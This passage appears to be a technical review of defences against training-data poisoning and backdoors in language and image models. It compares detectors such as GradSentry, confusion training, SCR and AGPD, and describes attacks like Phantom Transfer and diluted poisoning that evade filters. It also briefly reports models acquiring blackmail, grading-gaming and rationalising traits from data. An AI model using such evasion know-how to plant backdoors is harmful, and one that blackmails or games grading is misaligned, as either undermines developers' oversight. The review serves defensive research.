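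1. Calculate the sample's gradient at the output layer, before fine-tuning starts.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divide each by their sum to get the shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Calculate the normalised entropy, H = −(1/log 16) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.
5. Flag the sample if H is above a threshold.

H is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. The calculation is easier to follow with three singular values, so that the divisor is log 3, or 1.099. Shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give

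(0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150) / 1.099 = 0.36,

while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give

(0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361) / 1.099 = 0.99.

A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second sample. GradSentry bases its threshold on a dip between the low and high scores in the dataset, and uses 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

The developers attribute the high scores to a difference between the gradients of clean and poisoned samples. A clean sample mostly reinforces what the pretrained model already knows, so its gradient follows a few directions that are already strong in the weights. A poisoned sample has to preserve the ordinary answer and also teach the model to link the trigger to the malicious response, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

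GradSentry also argues against clustering. Clustering struggles when poison is very rare or in the majority, and it needs enough samples to form groups. Comparing samples with one another also takes much more computation as the dataset grows. GradSentry scores each sample alone, although the threshold still depends on the whole dataset.

### How it compares with clustering

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the whole prompt in the style of the Bible. Poison made up 10% of the data. The backdoors worked 50% to 99.5% of the time without a defence, and never worked after GradSentry filtered the data. The table compares GradSentry's detection results with those of GraCeFul, which clusters gradients from the same layer. The last two columns come from tests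 on data with no poison.

| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | Clean data GradSentry removed | Clean data GraCeFul removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 70–73% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 10.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 100% | 97–98% | 98–99.6% | 99–99.8% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

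With 10% poison, GraCeFul had a higher F1 than GradSentry's single score in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. On WebQA, only 54% to 58% of the samples that GradSentry flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned samples there, but the backdoors still never worked after its filtering.

GradSentry's advantage appears when the share of poison is unusual. Its recall was 100% at every share from 1% to 90%. Above 50%, its average F1 was 98.8%, while GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or less. GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters, so it discarded nearly half of WebQA when none of it was poisoned. GradSentry also did worse at low poison shares, because of false alarms. At 5% and below, its F1 averaged 82%, which at full recall means roughly three in ten flagged samples were clean.

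GradSentry was also the fastest of the three, taking 99 to 209 seconds per dataset, compared with 194 to 584 for GraCeFul and 249 to 964 for CUBE. At the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, scoring the 52,000 samples in Alpaca would take 17 to 43 minutes on similar hardware. GradSentry would also avoid the 730 terabytes of stored gradients, because it keeps only one number per sample.

### Poison or length?

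The four attacks used different triggers, but every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. GradSentry examines the gradient at the output layer, where the answer has the most direct effect, so the four attacks effectively tested it on only one kind of poison.

The shared ending also made the poisoned answers longer, and length alone can raise the score. The earlier formula for a last-layer gradient covers a single prediction. For a whole answer, the gradient is a sum with one such term for each token t that the model is trained to predict:

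G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ.

Each term is a single pattern with one singular value. An answer of T tokens therefore has at most T singular values above zero, and its normalised entropy can't exceed log T / log 16. If fine-tuning trains the model only on the answer, as is usual, a six-token answer can score at most 0.65. At the default threshold of 0.7, GradSentry can't flag any answer shorter than seven tokens, whatever its content. The answer "59°" from the pro-British dataset would pass for this reason alone.

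Answers to trivia questions are often just a name. The malicious ending adds about a dozen tokens, so a filter that removed long answers might have done nearly as well on these datasets. A comparison of different parts of the model is consistent with this. In the last layer, the parts whose gradients depend only on the answer tokens reached an F1 of 98.9% to 99.9% at their best thresholds, while the two parts whose gradients also depend on the prompt reached 84% and 93%. These results also fit the explanation in *GradSentry*, that the signal is clearest close to the output. *GradSentry* doesn't test clean answers with harmless endings of the same length, which would help to separate the two explanations. Its evasion test also kept the malicious ending, so the 100% recall in that test doesn't show which explanation is right.

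High entropy may also be a mark of good data. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li et al., 2025) measures effective rank, which is e raised to the power of the unnormalised spectral entropy. For one part of the attention layers in Qwen2.5-7B, the average effective rank was 165 for samples with high scores on a common quality measure and 12.5 for samples with low scores. Difficult mathematics problems with written-out reasoning reached 510. These figures come from attention layers and use all the singular values, so they don't show that GradSentry would remove such samples. But they make it risky to assume that a filter tested on short factual answers would work on reasoning data, which is long and which developers especially want to keep.

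Harmful data with no added phrase may need a different gradient score. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning samples whose gradients align with unsafe behaviour, including insecure code that makes a model broadly harmful. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.865. If the scores for harmful and harmless samples followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about a fifth of the harmful samples at a false-positive rate of 1%.

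### What a second signal could add

No published detector appears to combine spectral entropy with a second signal, but the WebQA results for GradSentry and GraCeFul show how two simple fusion rules would have performed. GradSentry caught all the poison, so flagging every sample that either detector flags could not have improved recall. GraCeFul's scores imply that it flagged no clean samples when poison was present. Flagging only the samples that both detectors flag would have removed all of GradSentry's false alarms and kept GraCeFul's recall of 89% to 90%, which was enough to stop the backdoors.

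On the unpoisoned version of WebQA, the same rule would have discarded at most 10.6% of the data, while GraCeFul alone discarded 47.5%. A second signal would have helped here by reducing false alarms rather than by finding more poison. But if the poisoned answers had been too short for GradSentry to flag, requiring agreement would have let all of them through.

### Making only the backdoor learnable

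An earlier attempt to get a single strong signal changed how the model was trained instead of the statistic used for detection. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) objected that most detectors train a model in the usual way and then hope the poison has left a visible trace, which may be weak or which the attacker may have suppressed. But once the data has arrived, the defender controls training and the attacker cannot interfere.

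Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of trusted clean samples. It works like this:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset in the usual way.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect dataset and keeps its labels. The other comes from the trusted set and gets random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the model can't memorise them.
3. Give the mislabelled batch more weight. The combined loss is [loss(suspect) + (λ − 1) · loss(mislabelled)] / λ, with λ greater than 2.
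4. Discard the suspect samples with the highest loss and repeat, so that poison makes up more of what remains.
5. Flag every sample in the original dataset whose given label the model still predicts.

Training on the wrong labels destroys the model's learned links between ordinary features and classes, such as antlers and "deer" or wheels and "truck". The trusted pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them leaves the link between the odd pixel and "deer" intact. The model then gets real deer wrong but still classifies the poisoned truck as a deer. That prediction matches the truck's label, which identifies the truck as poisoned. The defender also doesn't need to know whether poison has a high or low loss in normal training, because this method makes clean samples hard to fit.

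Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with seven other detectors. They used 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, and counted a detector as successful if it caught more than 80% of the poison. With 2,000 trusted samples, confusion training succeeded in all 20 settings. Its lowest recall was 94%, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.5%. SPECTRE came next with 14 successes, while activation clustering and spectral signatures had 10 each. The 80% rule ignores false positives, so some of those successes would be of little use. Spectral signatures passed one GTSRB test while flagging 38% of the clean images.

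The same results also give a reason to combine detectors. In 19 of the 20 settings, at least one of the seven older detectors caught more than 80% of the poison. Under the "any" rule, SPECTRE, SCAn (which compares how representations vary across classes) and SentiNet (which looks for small regions of a picture that control the prediction) would together have caught that much in at least 18 settings. But on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 the three would together have flagged between 7.5% and 14.9% of the images, compared with 2.2% for confusion training, which also had wider coverage. Choosing those three also requires knowing the results in advance.

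### Where confusion training weakens

The original tests already showed some weaknesses. Recall slipped against two related attacks, Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned. With 250 trusted samples instead of 2,000, the false-positive rate rose as high as 21%. The method was also unstable with two of the four model designs. However, it scaled well to ImageNet's 1.3 million images, where it caught at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged 0.1% of the clean images.

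Later researchers found larger gaps in confusion training. In *RPP*'s comparison of ten image attacks, it caught at least 82% of the poison from nine of them but only 22% from Narcissus, while flagging 17.5% of the clean samples. ASSET did well against Narcissus, so it would have been a valuable second detector. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that confusion training struggles when the defender trains only a small classifier on top of a fixed model, because the training can then overwrite less of what the model knows about clean data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack whose backdoor features are damaged along with the ordinary ones, so the poison doesn't remain learnable.

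A detector can therefore seem to catch every kind of attack only because the tests left out the ones it misses. The 2022 benchmark was much more varied than GradSentry's. It included both mislabelled and clean-label samples, and both fixed and changing triggers, but it still didn't reveal the weakness against Narcissus.

*SCR*, published in November 2026, tested confusion training on 30 combinations of attack and image dataset, with 30 trusted samples per class. The method caught more than 80% of the poison in 23 combinations and none in six. For a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, 30 per class is only 300 samples, so part of the decline may be due to the smaller trusted set rather than new attacks.

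### A newer candidate, and how single it is

SCR's own detector caught at least 98.2% of the poison in all 30 settings. It tries to rebuild each sample's representation as a weighted average of trusted samples from the same class:

h̃ = Σ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1.

SCR chooses the weights α separately for each sample to bring h̃ as close as possible to the sample's actual representation h, with a small penalty for relying too heavily on a few trusted samples. The remainder, h − h̃, is the part of h that can't be reproduced from clean examples. An unusual but clean image may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a direction shared by many remainders in a class and scores each sample by how far it lies in that direction. When the developers scored samples by the size of the remainder instead, average recall fell from above 99% to between 16% and 70%, depending on the dataset.

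SCR searches only the classes whose shared shift is much stronger than is typical across the dataset. Without this check, recall stayed almost the same, but the average false-positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. The check assumes that the attacker has targeted a single class, and the developers leave attacks on several classes to future work.

Confusion training has a similar step. Like earlier clustering detectors, it fits a mixture of bell curves to find the classes that seem to contain poison. It then uses the model's predictions to flag samples in those classes only. The best-known case for one better signal is therefore partly a hybrid, although it uses clustering to limit false alarms, not to cover new attacks.

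*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which covers pictures paired with text, reaches the opposite conclusion about how many measurements a detector needs. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that the most informative measurement varies between attacks, so their detector ranks samples by six measurements, including how often a phrase recurs and whether similar-looking pictures have similar text. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean samples. SCR had slightly higher recall and an average false-positive rate below 2% on each of its datasets, but it had trusted examples of every class to compare against. Captions and open-ended answers don't come in classes, so a defender can't apply SCR to them directly.

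## The case against relying on sample screening

SCR, confusion training and TraceGuard measure different things, but all assume that a poisoned sample differs measurably from a clean one. According to the third view, some poison violates that assumption. If a detector flags poisoned and clean samples at the same rate, then R = F in the precision formula and precision equals p, the poisoned share of the dataset, which is no better than deleting samples at random. Adding more such detectors doesn't help, because the "any" rule raises recall and false alarms together. If three detectors each flag 5% of all samples independently, the combination catches 14% of the poison and discards 14% of the clean data. A combination could still work if poison changed how two scores vary together without changing either score's own distribution, but the defender would have to know what change to look for.

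### Filters that work on older attacks

The best evidence for this view is Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues published in February 2026 and have since revised. A model with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and the attacker discards any answer that shows the preference openly. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining answers acquires the preference. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers asked the trained model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target, which models trained on clean answers almost never did.

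This attack can work between unrelated models, whereas subliminal learning from number sequences works poorly between them. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the strength of the effect is hard to predict. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, while Gemma 4 named him only 6% of the time.

Draganov and colleagues screened the data with two main filters. One compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in reference data. The other used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, as a judge. Each filter had a basic version, for a defender who doesn't know the attack, and an informed version. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the target and the model that wrote the data.

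Both filters can catch older attacks. On a standard backdoor dataset with an invented word as the trigger, the basic versions caught every poisoned sample. The word filter raised no false alarms, and the judge flagged 6% of the other samples, which lacked the trigger but were objectionable anyway. On a dataset that gives a model a Hitler persona, the informed versions caught every poisoned sample with almost no false alarms. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every poisoned sample, but the word filter caught none.

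The researchers also rebuilt two attacks by Davies and colleagues that encode information in harmless-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. For each attack, they used a stronger judge, GPT-5, and gave it the codebook along with 1,035 encoded samples mixed with 1,035 ordinary ones. GPT-5 removed all the encoded samples and none of the ordinary ones.

The same kinds of filter flagged very few Phantom Transfer samples. The last column gives each row's total, which is the most the four filters could catch together under the "any" rule if no two flagged the same sample.

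| Target | Basic word filter | Informed word filter | Basic judge | Informed judge | All four, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 17.5% |

On a comparable clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of the samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. The word filter was therefore barely better than chance, and the judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. The judge's result is less surprising because Draganov and colleagues had used the same model to discard revealing answers when they built the poisoned datasets, so it was screening data it had already passed. But an attacker could screen their poisoned data in the same way with any publicly available filter.

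### What the filters leave behind

The researchers then trained models on the filtered data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence, with random removal of 10% of the data for comparison. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags samples that end up alone after only a few splits. The trained classifier is a small Gemma model that learned from labelled examples of clean data and all four poisons, which a real defender wouldn't have.

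| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

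Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so a difference of less than about 20 points could be chance. By that standard, none of the four detectors that use representations had a clear effect, although activation clustering gave slightly lower figures than random removal for every target. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes, but it didn't help with the United Kingdom.

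The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely and roughly halved the success of the Catholicism attack. It chose the right label for only about 30% of samples, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five labels. Single answers therefore contain some evidence of the poison, but not much.

These results don't show that a hybrid detector would fail, because Draganov and colleagues ran each defence separately and did not test likelihood or gradient detectors. As described earlier, the representation detectors were also handicapped by a separate sentence encoder and a dataset with no clean samples.

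A fully poisoned dataset also makes it hard to judge a filter by whether the attack still succeeds. A filter that caught 90% of 50,000 poisoned samples would leave 5,000, all of them poisoned. In another of the group's tests, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts were enough to make a model name the target more than half the time. The low flag rates are therefore stronger evidence than the attack success rates, but the flag rates were measured only for word counts and judges.

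### Where the poison might be

The researchers don't know what the poison consists of. In a follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), they write that even when they know the target, they can't point to a place in the data and say "look at that poison right there". The informed judge should have removed the poison if a few revealing answers were responsible, and paraphrasing should have stopped the attack every time if the preference depended on particular words.

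Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that ordinary subliminal learning works mainly through a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. A defender would then have one direction to look for. But Draganov and colleagues could not reproduce Phantom Transfer this way. When they used a steering vector instead of an instruction to give the first model its preference, its answers praised the target openly. Yet in most settings, models trained on those answers named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time.

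The attack's main weakness is that it needs a large share of the data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor. A reader of *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggested in a comment that the results differ because clean answers to ordinary prompts counteract a general preference, while clean text without a rare trigger does not weaken a backdoor.

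A triggered version of Phantom Transfer fits this explanation. Half of its 50,000 samples were clean, yet mentioning Reagan still made the trained models more likely to favour Catholicism. The informed judge and paraphrasing also failed to stop this version.

If the explanation is right, an attacker who can poison only 0.1% of a web corpus would probably fail to plant a general preference this way. The danger is greater in fine-tuning, where a single model may write most of the data.

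### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can activate poisoned data that has no effect by itself. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

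The extra training steps don't explain the result. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and changed the mixture, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none of them were.

The effect also appears when the poisoned samples show something unusual. After fine-tuning on 600 examples of outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B answered other questions like someone from the 19th century 8% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 72%. In an image classifier, the poisoned samples were digits with a white patch and the wrong label. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the error rate on other patched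 digits from 10% to 60.5%.

The effect was smaller in a test of harmful behaviour. The poisoned samples showed a model gaming the grading of its tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. With a dataset of the same size that was 80% clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, the rate didn't change.

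Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large weights. Every poisoned sample contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so either could account for the trait. If a is the weight on the task and b the weight on the trigger, any weights with a + b = 1 fit a dataset of only poisoned samples. If the penalty were, for example, a² + 9b², which penalises weight on the trigger more heavily, it would be lowest at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with lists would then score only 0.1 for the trait. Adding clean samples, which contain the task without the trait, pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1, so the same question scores close to 1.

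A model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would appear normal to a defender, and the same samples could have little influence in one dataset and a lot in another. Methods that judge samples or batches in isolation can therefore miss the poison, but the whole mixture still contains signals a detector could use. Every poisoned prompt contained the name Michael, and removing it from all of them eliminated the effect in the German experiment. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, since unrelated instructions did not produce the effect. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, notes that they used small models and datasets they had constructed.

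### Inherited traits that survive filtering

Filters can also fail to remove traits that nobody planted. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example responses. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotions when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

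To find the source of these traits, they took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't have them. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts with responses from different models. The date confusion and blackmail remained when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they were Olmo's original training responses. With responses from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the fine-tuned model's scores on these two traits also tended to follow those of the model that wrote the responses. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the responses, so it probably had a different cause.

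The researchers then looked for the responses that caused the date confusion and the blackmail. Of the 10,000 cases, 734 had a response that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's in the first group removed the date confusion, and doing so in the second removed the blackmail. Deleting the same prompts and responses had almost no effect, so a filter that deletes samples would have failed even if it had found exactly these groups.

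The Google DeepMind team suggests that milder examples of the trait elsewhere in the data compensate for the deleted ones. The model may also infer a general character from the responses, one that the remaining responses still fit. Replacing responses, unlike deleting them, also gives the model examples of different behaviour. A few responses can bring a trait back. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail. In all 89 cases, one of the models had refused a request.

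Other researchers have seen similar transfers in open models. Conmy, in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced the transfer of negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained three models on responses from a model that rationalises its choices, and all three learned to do the same. This could happen even if no answer in the data broke a rule, so a filter that looks for violations would have nothing to flag.

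These experiments selected data by its visible content, such as whether a response mentions a date. They did not test whether likelihood or gradient scores would select more useful samples. Even better selection might not help if deletion is the wrong remedy.

### What a clean copy reveals

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) is the most direct reply to the claim that Phantom Transfer leaves no usable trace. It used Phantom Transfer's poisoned and clean datasets to test GradDiff, a method that compares the gradients of poisoned and clean answers. GradDiff identified the planted preference without any information about the target.

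These figures come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written news summary, so they are less reliable than the post it summarizes. The test data had 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer. For the four targets, GradDiff produced the labels "British spelling", "devotional language", "US politics" and "Soviet history". A similar method that compares activations produced less clear labels.

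The pairs help because subtracting the gradient of a clean answer to the same question removes most of the large part that concerns the question and hides the preference. In the earlier notation, this leaves the shared part δu and some noise. If the noise has a length of 1 and δ is 0.05, the shared part is too small to see in one pair. But if the noise points in unrelated directions across pairs, averaging 4,000 of them reduces its length to 1/√4000, or about 0.016, making the shared part about three times as long as the noise.

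Rosser and colleagues also tried to remove a preference they already knew about. According to Barlark, replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean counterparts cut mentions of the target from 63% to 31% when a new method, SwapMagic, chose which ones to replace. Mentions fell to 37% with MAGIC, an existing method for estimating how each sample affects the trained model, to 54% with an LLM judge, and to 61% with random choice. If these numbers are right, some samples matter much more than others, which is hard to reconcile with a preference spread evenly over the data. Screening could then work better than the Phantom Transfer tests suggest, provided the score measures each sample's effect.

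However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The same summary reports that the methods were slow and expensive, and that early tests in more realistic settings failed. A defender also rarely has a clean copy of suspect data. A trusted model could answer the same prompts, but its answers would also differ in style and knowledge, and those differences would remain after the subtraction. If the trusted answers were good enough, the defender could train on them instead.

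### Defences that don't judge single samples

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, comparisons of whole datasets, and audits of the trained model, but they did not test the use of source records. The Gemini experiments offer some indirect support for it, because two of the traits could be predicted from which model wrote the responses, whereas deleting responses by their content hardly changed those traits. Source records are most practical for fine-tuning, where a developer chooses the sources, and less useful for text from the open web. For example, a page's address doesn't show who wrote the comments on it, and Graf and colleagues' simulated attack used comments.

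Even the trained classifier could be useful for comparing whole datasets, for the same reason that a likelihood ratio works better on a batch than on one sample. Suppose the classifier is right for 30% of the samples in every class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four labels. It would then label about 300 of 1,000 pro-British samples as pro-British, but only about 175 of 1,000 clean ones. Chance would move either count by only about 12 to 15, so the difference would be obvious. This test needs labelled examples of the poison. The prompt search by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, described earlier, doesn't need them, but it recovered animal preferences from number sequences rather than preferences from ordinary text. Comparing datasets could also raise false alarms, because two large clean datasets will almost always differ in some way.

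Draganov and colleagues audited the models with Petri, a framework in which one model questions another and a judge reviews the conversation. Its scores hardly distinguished poisoned models from a clean one. Asking direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked much better for the simple attack. A GPT-5 judge found something wrong in 100% of those evaluations, compared with 30% for the clean model. If repeated evaluations were independent, a clean model would fail five in a row only 0.2% of the time. Results were mixed when the researchers gave models an opening such as "My loyalty is to" and let them continue.

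Direct questions work well for detecting an attack that changes a model's stated preferences, but both they and the unfinished sentences did much worse when the attack had a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. The poisoned agents passed standard command-line tests for the same reason.

Auditors can look inside the model as well as question it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in test models, including some with backdoors and some trained by subliminal learning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in plain text. Auditing agents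 with these descriptions did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which its developer has but the customers of a closed model usually don't.

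## Do combined detectors catch more, and at what cost in false alarms?

Many papers report several detectors' recall on each attack, which allows a rough check of whether the detectors miss different poisoned examples. Far fewer combine the detectors and measure the result.

### Which attacks each detector misses

One of the wider comparisons is a few years old. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, ran nine detectors on ten backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10. Eight were existing methods and the ninth was their own, AGPD. It uses a different gradient from the per-sample gradient described earlier. Instead of measuring how the weights would change, it measures how the model's score for a sample's label would respond to a change in the activations h at some layer:

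g = ∂(score for label y) / ∂h.

AGPD is based on the idea that a backdoored model has to bring truck images with the trigger and real deer images to the same region of its representations from quite different starting points, so their gradients should point in different directions. AGPD measures the angle between each sample's g and that of a trusted image from the same class. It finds classes whose gradients point in an unusually wide range of directions, then removes the samples in those classes whose gradients point furthest from the trusted image's. In the tests, it had ten trusted images per class.

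These averages over the ten attacks come from the paper's results:

| Detector | Main signal | Average recall | Average false-positive rate | Attacks with recall above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Activations | 0% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Spectral signatures | Activations | 12.9% | 2.8% | 0 |
| Beatrix | Activations | 22.7% | 8.9% | 1 |
| SCAn | Activations | 87.4% | 0.7% | 9 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss | 51.9% | 6.3% | 4 |
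| ASSET | Loss | 19.1% | 36.2% | 1 |
| STRIP | Predictions on altered images | 59.9% | 10.1% | 4 |
| Cognitive Distillation | Parts of the image that drive the prediction | 77.8% | 29.6% | 8 |
| AGPD | Activation gradients | 96.5% | 0.2% | 10 |

If a defender could choose the best of the nine detectors for each attack, average recall would be 99.1%, 2.7 points above AGPD. Without AGPD, the best choice for each attack would average 97.4%, ten points above SCAn. That whole gap comes from CTRL, a clean-label attack. SCAn caught none of its poison, while STRIP and Cognitive Distillation each caught more than 99%. The detectors available before AGPD missed different attacks, but AGPD's better signal removed most of the benefit of choosing between detectors.

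The remaining 2.7 points may still matter. AGPD caught only 88% to 90% of the poison in three of the attacks, and SCAn caught 96% to 99% in the same three. Flagging every image that either detector flags would give an average recall of at least 99.1% and an average false-positive rate of at most 0.9%. In the Adap-Blend attack, with 5,000 poisoned images, AGPD alone would miss about 530 and the pair would miss at most 42. Several image attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so this difference could decide whether the backdoor survives. But it is easy to find a good pair after seeing the results. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, AGPD averaged 99.9% recall over eight attacks, so a second detector could not have added much.

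Yuan and colleagues suggest that activation clustering had an average recall of 0% because the poisoning rate was high, and the numbers support this. Attacks with wrong labels added about 5,000 poisoned images to the target class's 5,000 clean ones, and clean-label attacks altered 2,500 of the images already in it. About half of the class was poisoned in both cases, so the poisoned images did not form the small cluster that the method looks for.

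In another test, the researchers spread the same amount of poison over five target classes, so that it made up about a sixth of each. Activation clustering caught 87% of the poison on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, while SCAn caught none in any of the five attacks. A defender who had dropped activation clustering because of the first table would have lost the better of these two detectors. AGPD had 97% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.06%, which again leaves little for a second detector to add.

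### When every detector misses the same poison

Detectors with different designs can still fail together. *RPP* tested three on handwritten digits with unequal class sizes. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, activation clustering caught 62% of the poison, ASSET 88% and SCALE-UP 99%. When it was 200 times the size, none of them caught more than 0.1%, and the "any" rule would have caught at most 0.2%. The attacks also tended to work better on unequal classes. This result is worrying for hybrids because real datasets are often unbalanced, while most published tests use classes of equal size.

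False alarms also changed with class sizes. At a ratio of 100 to 1, SCALE-UP still caught all the poison but flagged 84% of the clean samples, compared with 17.5% at 2 to 1. Thresholds set on a balanced dataset may therefore be badly wrong on an unbalanced one.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that used 20 poisoned images and came close to defeating all three kinds of signal. PoisonSpot, which tracks each sample's gradients through training, gave many clean images scores as high as those of the poisoned ones. The poisoned images did not form the separate cluster that Beatrix is designed to detect, and most of them overlapped with clean images of the same class. Their log-likelihoods also overlapped substantially with those of clean images. The signals were tested separately, so combining them might still reveal a subtle pattern, but a vote between these detectors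 would mostly flag clean images.

Many language-model developers score the quality of their fine-tuning data and keep only the best of it. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also removes samples that weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Openly harmful samples tended to get low scores. But samples that looked harmless and had the same effect often scored as well as ordinary data, so removing them would also have removed a lot of good data. With one scoring method, the share of toxic samples rose after filtering, because the filter removed a larger proportion of the harmless data than of the toxic data.

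They then examined the gradients of the samples left after a filter removed the lowest-scoring 90%. At each layer of the model, they compared each sample's gradient with the average gradients of known harmful and known safe examples. Some of the remaining samples had gradients like those of openly harmful data, particularly in the lower and middle layers, and models fine-tuned on high-scoring samples of this kind became more harmful.

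A hybrid needs this sort of disagreement between signals. Some quality scores are based on perplexity, but quality scores are not one of the three signals covered here. The gradient comparison was also an analysis, with no threshold or false-positive rate. Harmful and harmless samples overlapped in the lower layers and separated more clearly in the upper ones, so a filter built on the lower layers, where the resemblance was strongest, might flag much harmless data.

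### A direct test of fusion

Tamang ran the nearest thing to a direct test, combining two activation signals and comparing the result with each. The fused score is

g = ½ŝ + ½f,

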